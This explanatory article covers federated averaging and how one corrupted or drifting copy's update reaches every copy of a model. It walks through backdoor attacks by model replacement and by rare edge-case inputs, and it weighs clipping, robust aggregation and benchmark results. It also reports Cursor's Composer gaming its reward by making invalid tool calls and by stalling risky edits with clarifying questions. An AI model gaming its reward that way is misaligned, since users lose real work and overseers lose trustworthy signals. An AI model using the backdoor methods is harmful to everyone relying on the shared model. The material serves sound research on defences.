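# How one corrupted copy's update can reach every copy of an AI model through averaging

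## How averaging joins the copies of a model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Because weights are numbers, an operator can train copies of a network on different data on many machines at once, then combine the copies by averaging their weights. Engineers call this federated learning when the data stay on the machines that produced them, as when phones jointly train a keyboard's word predictor. Averaging lets each copy benefit from data it never saw, but it also passes to every copy a share of whatever went wrong in any one of them, whether from tampering, hardware failure, or training that slowly led it off course.

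### One round, step by step

The standard method is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced at Google. It runs in rounds. A central server holds the shared weights. At the start of a round it picks a random fraction of the copies (the paper's word is "clients") and sends them those weights. Each chosen copy then trains on its own data by gradient descent: it works out which way to nudge every weight so that its predictions improve, takes a small step that way, and repeats this for one or more passes over the data. It sends back its new weights and keeps the data. The server averages what comes in, giving more say to copies with more data, and the next round starts from the result. In symbols:

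$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $t$ is the round number, and $w_{t+1}$ denotes the new shared weights. $K$ copies took part, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ denotes the weights of copy $k$ after its local training. Copy $k$ trained on $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all $K$ copies, so the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one.

A copy's update is the difference between its weights after local training and the shared weights it started from, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$. Because the fractions add up to one, the formula can be rewritten as

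$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

so averaging the weights and averaging the updates come to the same thing. The second form is the more useful one here, because it isolates what a single copy does to everybody else. Copy $k$ moves the shared model by exactly $(n_k/n)\,\Delta_k$, its share of the data times its update. Aggregation is the general name for this combining step, and the mean is only one way to do it.

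Averaging two networks doesn't always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this on a small model that reads handwritten digits. They trained two instances on separate sets of 600 images and averaged them weight by weight. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either instance alone. A common explanation is that networks with different starting points store the same skill in different places, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated numbers. FedAvg avoids this problem by starting every copy from the same shared weights in every round. The copies must also not drift too far apart between averages. In one of the paper's experiments, which trained a model on Shakespeare's plays, very long stretches of local training made progress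 stall or reverse.

Within that limit, long local training is useful because copies exchange weights less often, and that exchange is the main bottleneck. On the digit task, a larger network reached 99% accuracy after 18 rounds of FedAvg, compared with 626 rounds when each copy took a single step before averaging. In a bigger test, on 10 million social-network posts grouped by author into more than 500,000 simulated clients, FedAvg needed 35 rounds to reach the accuracy that the single-step method reached in 820. Longer local training also creates a safety risk, because a copy can move further in a bad direction before anything compares it with the rest.

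### Five copies and one bad number

Suppose that a model has a single weight, that its value is 10, and that five copies with equal amounts of data train it for one round. Four of them send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The fifth sends a corrupted update, one that pushes the shared model away from what its operators want, of −20. The mean is

$$\frac{0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2 - 20}{5} = -3.16$$

and the shared weight goes from 10 to 6.84. All five copies receive that value. The four sound ones had agreed, within a narrow range, that the weight should rise to about 11.05, and each of them now holds a value lower than the one it started with.

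Averaging has improved the fifth copy. Its own training had left it at −10, which is 21.05 below the value the others agreed on, and it is now only 4.21 below. The total error is still 21.05, but it is now split equally among the five copies. Synchronization generally does much the same to a single fault, which is why people can describe it as a cure or as a contagion. Which description fits depends on how a fifth of the error affects a model's behaviour. In a real network that effect is not proportional to the size of the error, so it has to be measured by experiment.

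A corrupted update does less damage when it is averaged with more sound ones. If 999 sound copies send an average update of 1.05 and one corrupted copy sends −20, the mean is 1.03 and the damage is hard to notice. In McMahan and colleagues' test on social-network posts, 200 clients took part in each round, so a client with a typical amount of data had a weight of about one two-hundredth, and only in rounds when the server picked it. Two features of the formula can weaken this dilution. First, a copy's weight, $n_k/n$, grows with its amount of data. If the corrupted copy in the five-copy example holds 600 training examples and the other four hold 100 each, the mean falls from −3.16 to −11.58. Second, the formula doesn't limit the size of $\Delta_k$, so a participant who is free to choose it can multiply it until it outweighs all the others.

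Real models have millions or billions of weights, and the server averages each one separately. An update can therefore look ordinary in nearly every weight and still carry a deliberate change in a few.

### Attack, fault and drift

A corrupted update can come from an attacker who controls a copy and chooses what it sends. The attacker may want to wreck the model. A more careful attacker will want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs and leaves ordinary performance intact, so the operators' usual tests don't detect it. The −20 can also come from an accidental fault, such as a bug that flips a sign, a failing memory chip or a batch of wrongly labelled examples.

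A copy can also drift, meaning that it does exactly what its designers built it to do but produces results they did not want. One documented example is Composer, the model in Cursor's code editor. Cursor turns users' reactions into a reward, a score that training pushes the model to raise. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the pipeline at first discarded every example in which the model had made an invalid tool call, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Because a broken call could never earn a bad score, Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. In a second case, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not caught the problem through monitoring and changed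 the reward.

The second case is a mild instance of goal drift, a gradual shift away from what developers trained a model to pursue or permit. It is evidence that learning from deployment can produce drift without an attacker. Because Cursor trains one model centrally, the case doesn't show how drift moves between copies.

The server's formula uses only each copy's weights and its count of examples, so a −20 from a saboteur affects the sum in the same way as a −20 from a faulty chip. McMahan and colleagues see an advantage in the server not needing to know where an update came from, because phones could then send theirs through an anonymizing network such as Tor. This helps privacy, but a server that does not know who sent an update cannot give less weight to a sender with a bad record. The paper lists clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems outside its scope.

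The cause does affect what bad updates tend to look like. An attacker can choose the size and direction of an update, and can adapt both to a known defence. Hardware faults aren't designed to avoid detection. Drift is likely to be small in any one round. Worse, if many copies learn from the same flawed reward, drift may push them all the same way at once, so the other copies no longer dilute it.

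Looking for the update that differs from the rest would not reliably catch all of these, because uncorrupted copies also send different updates when they see different data, which is called heterogeneity. McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by sorting the digit images by label and distributing them so that most clients held examples of only two digits. A client trained only on sevens and eights will send an update quite unlike the others, even though nothing is wrong with it. FedAvg still worked, but it needed 173 rounds instead of 18. Heterogeneity does not always slow training. When the same researchers gave each of 1,146 clients the lines of one speaking role in Shakespeare, FedAvg reached its target in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when they shuffled the lines evenly among the clients. They suspect that the few roles with a great many lines made local training especially productive.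 An update that lies far from the others may therefore be corrupted, or it may come from the only copy trained on a certain kind of data, in which case discarding it loses information that federated learning is meant to collect.

### Why synchronize at all

Geoffrey Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) makes the best-known argument for joining copies in this way. It contrasts digital computers with brains and with analog hardware that, like a brain, learns by exploiting the quirks of its own physical parts. When such hardware fails, its knowledge is lost, and the only way to pass that knowledge on is to train a newer device to mimic the older one's outputs, which is slow. Digital copies are identical, so thousands of them can train on thousands of datasets and pool the results by averaging their weight changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots have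 so much more knowledge than any one person. The abstract of his June 2025 talk, on the page for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, puts the advantage over people in sharing information at "millions of times". That is plausible as a count of bits, since a spoken sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits while one update to a model with a billion weights carries billions, though not all of those bits would count as knowledge.

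Hinton's examples, GPT-4 and Gemini, pooled what they learned during training, where one company controls the machines and chooses the data. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that models should also keep learning after release. He estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing goes to running models for users, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve them. Yet the facts that matter most for a model's job, such as how a particular organization works and which mistakes the model tends to make there, come up only in use. Patel expects that by the end of 2027 a model may work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and have whatever it learned in a good week trained into the base model that everyone uses. In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*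 (2025), he had imagined billions of human-like intelligences on a server that can "copy and merge all their learnings".

Patel argues that a model can't avoid changing its weights by holding enough of the recent past in its context (the text it has in view while working), because the memory this requires grows too fast. He estimates that Llama 3 70B, a widely used open model, needs 320 kilobytes for every token (a word or piece of a word) in context, but stored only 0.075 bits per token in its weights during training. He adds that compressing information into weights is also what lets a learner generalize.

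Patel's essay contains a more serious difficulty for averaging. Models need very large amounts of data to learn anything through their weights, so the online learners that companies have shipped so far each learn the same thing from all of their millions of users. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits, learns which suggestions people accept from over 400 million requests a day. But what is worth learning on the job differs from one job to the next, and Patel doubts that it fits into a shared training run. If he is right, averaging the copies would preserve what they have in common and lose much of what made each one's experience valuable. Patel does not propose averaging weights. The technique he discusses most is to train the base model to make the predictions it would have made with a whole session in its context. A bad session could still reach every user that way, but through the training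 data rather than the formula above.

### Where copies share weights today

As of October 2026, there is no known public account of a frontier assistant that averages weights learned by its deployed copies. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, explains that developers usually freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, and that what looks like memory is a separate database of notes the model can consult. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights. The article considers this good for now, because hostile users could otherwise teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, adds a commercial reason. Customers trust a model that works the same from day to day, while one that keeps learning might behave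 differently for different users. Synchronization would remove that last worry by giving all users the same model, but they would also all get its mistakes.

Cursor comes closest to live synchronization in a widely used product. It collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version of Composer, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it, sometimes only five hours after the last one. In a comparison on live users, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits survived in people's code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Cursor pools users' reactions. No copy of Composer trains separately, so there are no sets of weights to average. Google Research has published a "sleep" method in which a single model stops taking input and moves what it picked up in use into its own long-term weights.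 Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* presents this method as research that may or may not ship.

If large models come to learn in many places at once, the copies will probably exchange something smaller than full sets of weights, such as adapters. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the addition to each large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, two thin matrices of rank 8 hold about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is enough for small changes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. Copies can average their adapters with the same formula as before.

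Phone keyboards have used federated averaging of ordinary weights in production for years. In Gboard, Google's keyboard, small language models predict the next word, complete phrases and decode sliding gestures. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), federated learning has become the default way to train such models on what users type. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that every Gboard production model trained on user data now uses federated learning with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the finished model depends very little on any one person's data. The large language models behind Gboard's proofreading feature strain the system when trained on phones, so Google tunes them on synthetic text and uses small federated models to identify which of that text resembles real typing.

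Differential privacy also partly protects the average from a corrupted update, though this is a side effect. To provide differential privacy, Google's system clips each update, shrinking any that exceeds a set size, and then adds random noise. If the server in the five-copy example clipped updates at 2, the −20 would become −2 and the mean would be 0.44, which is less than half the average of the sound copies' updates but in the right direction. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) combines clipping and noise with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. This prevents Google from reading a person's typing out of their phone's update, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether that update looks like the others.

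## A single participant takes over a shared word predictor

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018, published at a conference in 2020), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues gave the first full demonstration that one copy can outweigh all the others in federated averaging. They trained a next-word predictor of the kind that phone keyboards use, and let one simulated user out of more than 80,000 cheat in one round. The shared model then almost always finished a sentence chosen by the attacker with the word the attacker wanted, and its other predictions were as good as before.

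The attacker in these experiments controls one copy or a few, for example on phones that carry malware. The attacker can change those copies' data, their training and the weights they send back, but not the server's averaging or the other copies. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that when a system includes millions of phones, its operator can't rule out that an attacker controls some of them.

Most of their backdoors are "semantic", meaning that they respond to ordinary, unaltered inputs. For example, an attacker could put a backdoor in a jointly trained sign-reading model so that every car that receives the model mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Without access to training, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards to get the same effect.

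### The arithmetic of model replacement

The paper writes the averaging step in a form that gives every copy an equal say:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i - G^t\right)$$

$G^t$ is the shared model in round $t$, and $L_i$ is the model that copy $i$ sends back, so $L_i - G^t$ is that copy's update. The system has $n$ copies, of which $m$ take part in the round. The operator sets the server's learning rate, $\eta$, to control how far one round can move the shared model. When $\eta = n/m$, the formula gives the plain mean of the $m$ returned models.

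Suppose an attacker controls copy $m$ and has trained a backdoored model $X$. If the attacker sends $X$ unchanged, that copy moves the shared model by $(\eta/n)(X - G^t)$. In both of the paper's main experiments, $n/\eta$ was about 100, so the shared model moved about 1% of the way towards $X$, and updates from the uncorrupted copies soon undid that change. Even if the attacker took part in every round and no other copy moved the model back, the shared model would need about 69 rounds to get halfway to $X$.

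Now let the attacker multiply the update by $n/\eta$ before sending it. The two fractions cancel:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i - G^t\right) = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i - G^t\right)$$

The result is $X$ plus whatever the uncorrupted copies contributed. Late in training that contribution is small, because the shared model already fits what the copies have in common, and the remaining differences point in many directions and mostly cancel. Every copy therefore receives a model very close to $X$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

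The five-copy example works the same way. The shared weight is 10, each copy's update counts equally in the average, and the fifth copy's target for the weight is 3. Without scaling, its update would be −7, but averaging divides each update by five, so it sends −35. If the other four updates cancel out, the mean is −7 and the weight becomes 3. If the other four are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the weight becomes 3.84. Replacement therefore works best on a model that has nearly finished training, when the other updates tend to cancel out.

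Ordinary accuracy doesn't collapse when one participant overwrites the whole model with $X$, because the attacker makes $X$ by training the current shared model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. $X$ is therefore almost the same network with the backdoor added. The factor doesn't have to be exact. On the word predictor, factors below 100 still gave high backdoor accuracy, and factors above 100 did not break the model's ordinary predictions.

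### What one round did

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the word predictor on Reddit posts from November 2017. Each of 83,293 users with 150 to 500 posts acted as one copy, and the server picked 100 of them per round to train a network with 10 million weights. The backdoor sentences included "pasta from Astoria is delicious" and "search online using Bing". A second experiment trained a network with 2.7 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using 100 copies, ten of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall.

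They ran five ordinary rounds, let one attacker into the next, and then continued without attackers to see how much of the backdoor would remain. Right after the attacker's round, almost 100% of backdoor inputs produced the attacker's chosen output in both experiments, with no effect on ordinary accuracy. An attacker who trained on the same doctored data but did not multiply the update could not plant a backdoor in a single round. When the researchers planted all ten of their sentences at once, the model gave the attacker's word at least 90% of the time for each one, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

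Some backdoors lasted longer than others. One of the weakest, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Sentences with unusual openings lasted longer, probably because the sound copies' data rarely contained anything to correct them. They also last because about 94% of the word predictor's weights represent individual words, and a copy changes only the weights for words in its own data, so the weights that a rare sentence depends on can go unchanged for many rounds. In the image model, the backdoor weakened after the attack and then grew stronger again, though the attacker did nothing more. The researchers think the sound copies' larger steps first moved the model away from $X$, but training later settled on a nearby solution that also contained the backdoor.

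How long a backdoor lasted also depended on when it was planted. Early in training, the uncorrupted copies are all learning the same common patterns, and their large combined update quickly overwrites a backdoor. Backdoors planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last a long time.

An attacker who controls several copies gets picked more often and can renew the backdoor. On the photographs, controlling 1% of the copies and multiplying their updates worked as well as controlling 20% without multiplying. On the word predictor, 8 users in 80,000 were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Without multiplication, the attacker would need at least 50 times as many users. The paper gives that number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of users, or about 2,000, in another.

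Two choices in the image experiment favoured the attacker. The researchers measured backdoor accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, and they divided the data so that no uncorrupted copy held any picture with the backdoor feature. They acknowledge that a backdoor fades faster when other copies hold similar pictures. The results on how long the backdoor lasts depend on these choices, but the calculation that lets one update replace the shared model does not.

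An operator could try to reject models that do badly on ordinary inputs, but this would also exclude honest copies with unusual data. In a test on the photographs, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tracked 100 rounds of training, starting from a shared model with 91% accuracy. Of the 100 participants, 28 submitted at least one model that did no better than guessing.

### Limiting the length of each update

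The attacker's multiplied update is very long, which suggests a simple remedy. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested it in a reply from Cornell and Google whose authors include McMahan, the lead author of the paper that introduced federated averaging. The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries, written $\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$. The server chooses a bound $M$ and, before averaging, replaces each update by

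$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M\right)}$$

Google clips Gboard updates this way for privacy. Clipping shortens any update longer than $M$ to length $M$ without changing its direction. A copy whose update counts for one thirtieth of the average therefore can't move the shared model by more than $M/30$ in a round, however much it multiplies its update.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person and 30 people in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. Other copies could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had not allowed in their image experiment. In most rounds, nine out of ten uncorrupted updates had a length below 2. With an attacker present in every round, limiting the length of each update to 3 largely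 stopped the backdoor and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose to do this alone, but it helped to add a little random noise, much less than differential privacy would normally require.

They also found that the attack's success depended heavily on the share of users who were corrupt, and that it weakened once that share fell below 1%. They note that a realistic phone system may have 10 million users or more, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. At 10 million users, 1% would be 100,000 compromised phones.

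This is good evidence that clipping blocks model replacement on a digit reader, but word predictors seem harder to protect. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried clipping with noise on their word predictor, with 50 corrupt copies among the 1,000 in the round, the attack still worked for some sentences. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. A bound of 15 on update length ruled out five of their ten sentences. A backdoor needs a longer update when it has to overturn something the model has learned well. They measured a length of 26.7 for "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious" and 89.5 for "pasta from Astoria is palatable", because the model was trained on millions of other contexts containing "is" and very few containing "palatable".

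*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a similar gap between digits and text. In a repeat of the digit experiment, a bound of 5 plus noise cut the backdoor's success from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, a bound of 10 still left three different backdoors working between 60% and 70% of the time. An operator therefore can't reuse one model's bound for another, and has to find one that is large enough for sound updates but too small for harmful ones, which may not exist for some tasks.

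Secure aggregation is a practical obstacle because it keeps the server from measuring any single update. Each phone would instead have to prove cryptographically that its update was short enough. Sun and colleagues described how to do this efficiently as an open research problem.

Clipping takes away most of the benefit of choosing one's own weights, but even perfect clipping leaves an attacker with the influence of an ordinary participant. *RoFL* (2021), a study of norm limits under secure aggregation, compared attackers who could send any update within the bound with attackers who followed the protocol but trained on doctored data. The second group reached at least 60% of the first group's backdoor accuracy on both tasks tested. Whether an ordinary participant's influence is harmless depends on how much a series of ordinary-sized updates can do.

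### Inputs that no other copy holds

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) argued that such updates can have a large effect if the attacker picks the right inputs. The paper's subtitle, *Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*, is a reply to Sun and colleagues. In the earlier digit experiment, sound copies kept supplying correctly labelled sevens, so every round of averaging partly repaired the damage. Wang and colleagues instead chose edge cases, which are inputs that a sound model would normally handle correctly but that almost never occur in anyone's data. Formally, each input in an edge-case set has a probability under the data distribution that is greater than zero but at most some small number $p$. Inputs that could never occur are excluded because they are easier to detect.

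They planted such backdoors in five models:

| Model | Copies (per round) | Rare input | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 (30) | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated label |
| Mood of tweets | 1,948 (10) | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
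| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 (100) | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word |

The backdoors worked when between 0.5% and 1% of all copies were corrupt. To test defences, the researchers let one attacker take part in every tenth round. When the attacker only trained on doctored data, clipping slowed the backdoor but did not stop it from building up over many rounds. An attacker who could also choose its own weights, and kept its update within the bound, defeated every defence the researchers tried, including Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

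The rarity of the edge-case examples explains much of this. When Wang and colleagues gave half of them to honest copies with the correct labels, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong, and it weakened further when honest copies held 90%. Wider networks were also easier to backdoor than narrow ones, which fits Bagdasaryan and colleagues' suspicion that backdoors occupy spare capacity. Shrinking a network to keep backdoors out also lowers its ordinary accuracy.

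The paper backs these experiments with a theorem. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network with adversarial examples can also be given a backdoor through a limited change to one layer's weights, from $W_l$ to $W'_l$, where

$$\lVert W_l - W'_l \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

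Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the alteration that fools the original network, and $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of backdoor inputs. The number $\rho_l$ is small when the layer represents some inputs in nearly redundant ways. The proof uses a change to the layer that has no effect on ordinary inputs and, on each backdoor input, produces what the adversarial example would have produced. These requirements form a set of linear equations, and the smallest solution obeys the bound. The bound grows with the number of backdoor inputs, so a backdoor that covers more of them may need a larger change to the weights. Sun and colleagues likewise found that the attack became harder as the attacker tried to change more people's sevens.

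If small alterations to an input can fool a network, a small alteration to its weights may be enough for a backdoor, and no limit on the alteration's length would exclude it without also excluding useful learning. But the theorem requires the layer's responses to all the inputs to be linearly independent. That is possible only if the layer takes in at least as many numbers as there are examples, which is rarely true of a full training set. The paper also proves that checking whether a network differs anywhere from the correct function is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Some methods could still find many real backdoors.

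The experiments support a more practical concern that defences against rare backdoors also remove rare knowledge. As Wang and colleagues added more noise to the shared model, the backdoor weakened, but the model's accuracy also fell, and it fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on other images. Krum rejected every update from a copy whose data included Southwest planes, whether or not the copy was honest.

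In a system of 10 million phones, a share of 0.5% means 50,000 corrupt ones. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that research has misjudged the danger to real deployments, and that simple defences make poisoning largely ineffective under realistic conditions. Their experiments concern untargeted attacks, which try to lower a model's overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the same is true of backdoors. The percentages are also less reassuring in smaller systems. If 20 hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital accounts for 5% of the copies.

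### Testing attacks and defences on equal terms

By the mid-2020s researchers had published dozens of attacks and defences, each tested with its own data, number of attackers and rules for who took part when. In the preprint *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), from VinUniversity in Vietnam and Vanderbilt University, built a common test bed with 14 attacks and 17 defences. They also found mistakes in earlier code. The code for A3FL, a well-known attack, allowed doctored images to contain values that no real image could have, and the attack became much less effective once they fixed this. Another paper had tested its backdoor on the same data used to plant it.

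In the main experiments, the attacker controlled 10% of all copies and doctored 20 of every 64 training examples. The server picked copies at random. The attack began after the model's normal training and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without it. The table gives the attack's average success rate over its last 30 rounds and, in brackets, the number of rounds after the attack in which the rate stayed above 50%. In the last row, all the corrupt copies attacked in a single round with multiplied updates.

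| Attack | Photographs, plain mean | Photographs, clipping | Handwriting, plain mean | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern in the image | 58.2% (263) | 48.9% (127) | 65.2% (48) | 66.9% (51) |
| Pattern split among copies | 37.8% (0) | 9.5% (0) | 0.2% (0) | 0.2% (0) |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% (0) | 46.8% (0) | 91.6% (198) | 93.8% (184) |
| Optimized pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% (299) | 90.0% (299) | 60.1% (40) | 64.7% (78) |
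| Optimized pattern (IBA) | 100% (299) | 100% (299) | 97.6% (299) | 98.0% (299) |
| Model replacement in one round | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |

Clipping almost eliminated model replacement, as Sun and colleagues had claimed. But it did little against most of the attacks that spread ordinary-sized updates over 300 rounds, as Wang and colleagues had warned. With no attacker present, clipping lowered accuracy only slightly, from 74.8% to 73.3%.

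Several attacks did worse than their inventors had reported. One attack splits a pattern among several corrupt copies, so that each plants a fragment. When the server picked copies at random, the split pattern did worse than the fixed one on photographs and failed completely on handwriting. The original experiments, in which splitting had seemed stronger, had all the attackers take part in the same rounds. Rare-input backdoors lasted longer than fixed patterns only on handwriting, although Dao and colleagues, who reported these figures, describe them as generally longer-lasting. On photographs the rare-input attack peaked at 50.5% under the plain mean and 51.5% with clipping, so it had little chance of scoring on a measure that counts rounds above 50%.

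The near-perfect results for optimized patterns also overstate how much averaging spreads from one copy to the rest, because much of that success comes from a weakness the model already had. These attacks use the shared model to search for a pattern that it already tends to misread. On the photographs, such patterns worked up to 60% of the time before any corrupt copy had sent a poisoned update.

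Many defences fell short too. FLAME, a filter that groups updates by similarity and discards suspicious ones, caught 11.5% of the corrupt updates in the fixed-pattern attack on photographs, and about 96% of the updates it discarded were sound. DeepSight, another filter, caught 10.4% on photographs but 93.7% on handwriting, so a filter that works well on one kind of data may not work as well on another. A third, BackdoorIndicator, had a false-positive rate of 99.1% in handwriting rounds with no attacker.

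Dao and colleagues also returned to the Reddit word predictor, using model replacement and the sentence "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious". When 10% of users were corrupt and the attack lasted 200 rounds, the model completed the sentence as the attacker wanted more than 95% of the time, and it still did so 200 rounds after the attack ended. This attacker was far stronger than the 8 users in the 2018 experiment, but the result confirms that sound copies can keep averaging for a long time without removing a backdoor that their own data never contradict.

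The speed of recovery also depends on the server's learning rate. In tests of plain averaging with a fixed pattern, a high rate let the backdoor in quickly but also let later sound updates remove it quickly, while a rate of 0.1 slowed both. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

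## Krum, median and trimmed mean tested against one corrupted copy

Clipping shortens a corrupted update, but the server still averages it in with the rest. An operator can instead replace the mean with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far a minority of bad updates can pull the result. The best-known rules are the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum. All four almost completely remove the effect of the −20 in the five-copy example and have mathematical guarantees. But the guarantees depend on how many copies take part and how similar their data are, and small groups often don't meet these conditions.

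### No weighted sum is safe

An operator might hope to keep the average and simply change the weights, for instance by giving less say to copies with little data. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this can't work. They considered every rule of the form

$$F(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

where $V_i$ is the update from copy $i$ and the $\lambda_i$ are fixed weights, none of them zero. Federated averaging is one such rule. Suppose copy $n$ wants the result to be some update $U$. It sends

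$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

When the server adds everything up, the other copies' updates cancel and only $U$ is left. That is the whole proof.

In the five-copy example, every $\lambda_i$ is 1/5 and the four sound updates add up to 4.2. To move the shared weight from 10 to 3, the five updates must total −35, so the corrupted copy sends −39.2. In the model replacement attack, the corrupted copy sent −35 for the same target and the weight ended at 3.84, because the attacker did not know what the other copies would send. Blanchard and colleagues assume the worst case, a Byzantine copy, which may send any update, including one chosen using the server's rule and all the other updates. The term comes from a 1982 paper on unreliable computers and covers crashes and faulty hardware as well as sabotage, so a rule that withstands one Byzantine copy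 also withstands one broken or drifting copy.

Adding more uncorrupted copies doesn't change the result, since the corrupted copy only has to send a larger update. Setting the corrupted copy's weight, $\lambda_n$, to zero would help, but the server would have to know which copy is corrupted. A safe rule therefore has to treat an update differently depending on its value. Clipping does this, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

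### How each rule works

The median and the trimmed mean handle each weight separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the values the copies sent, or the average of the two middle values if the number of copies is even. For the trimmed mean, the server chooses a fraction $\beta$ below one half, discards the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values, and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gave the first sharp analysis of both rules for training across many machines.

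With updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −20, the median is 1.0. A trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.2$ discards the lowest and highest values, −20 and 1.2, and averages the other three, which also gives 1.0. The trimmed mean discards a sound update along with the corrupted one because it always trims both ends.

Krum compares whole updates. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. The server first decides how many corrupted copies, $f$, it wants to withstand. For each update, it measures the squared distance to every other update, which is the sum over all weights of the squared differences. It keeps the $n - f - 2$ smallest of these distances and adds them up to get a score:

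$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to update $i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others. With five copies and $f = 1$, each score uses two neighbours:

| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.02 |
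| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.05 |
| −20 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 877.81 |

The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie. Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the copy with the lowest identifying number, so if the copies are numbered in this order, Krum returns 1.0.

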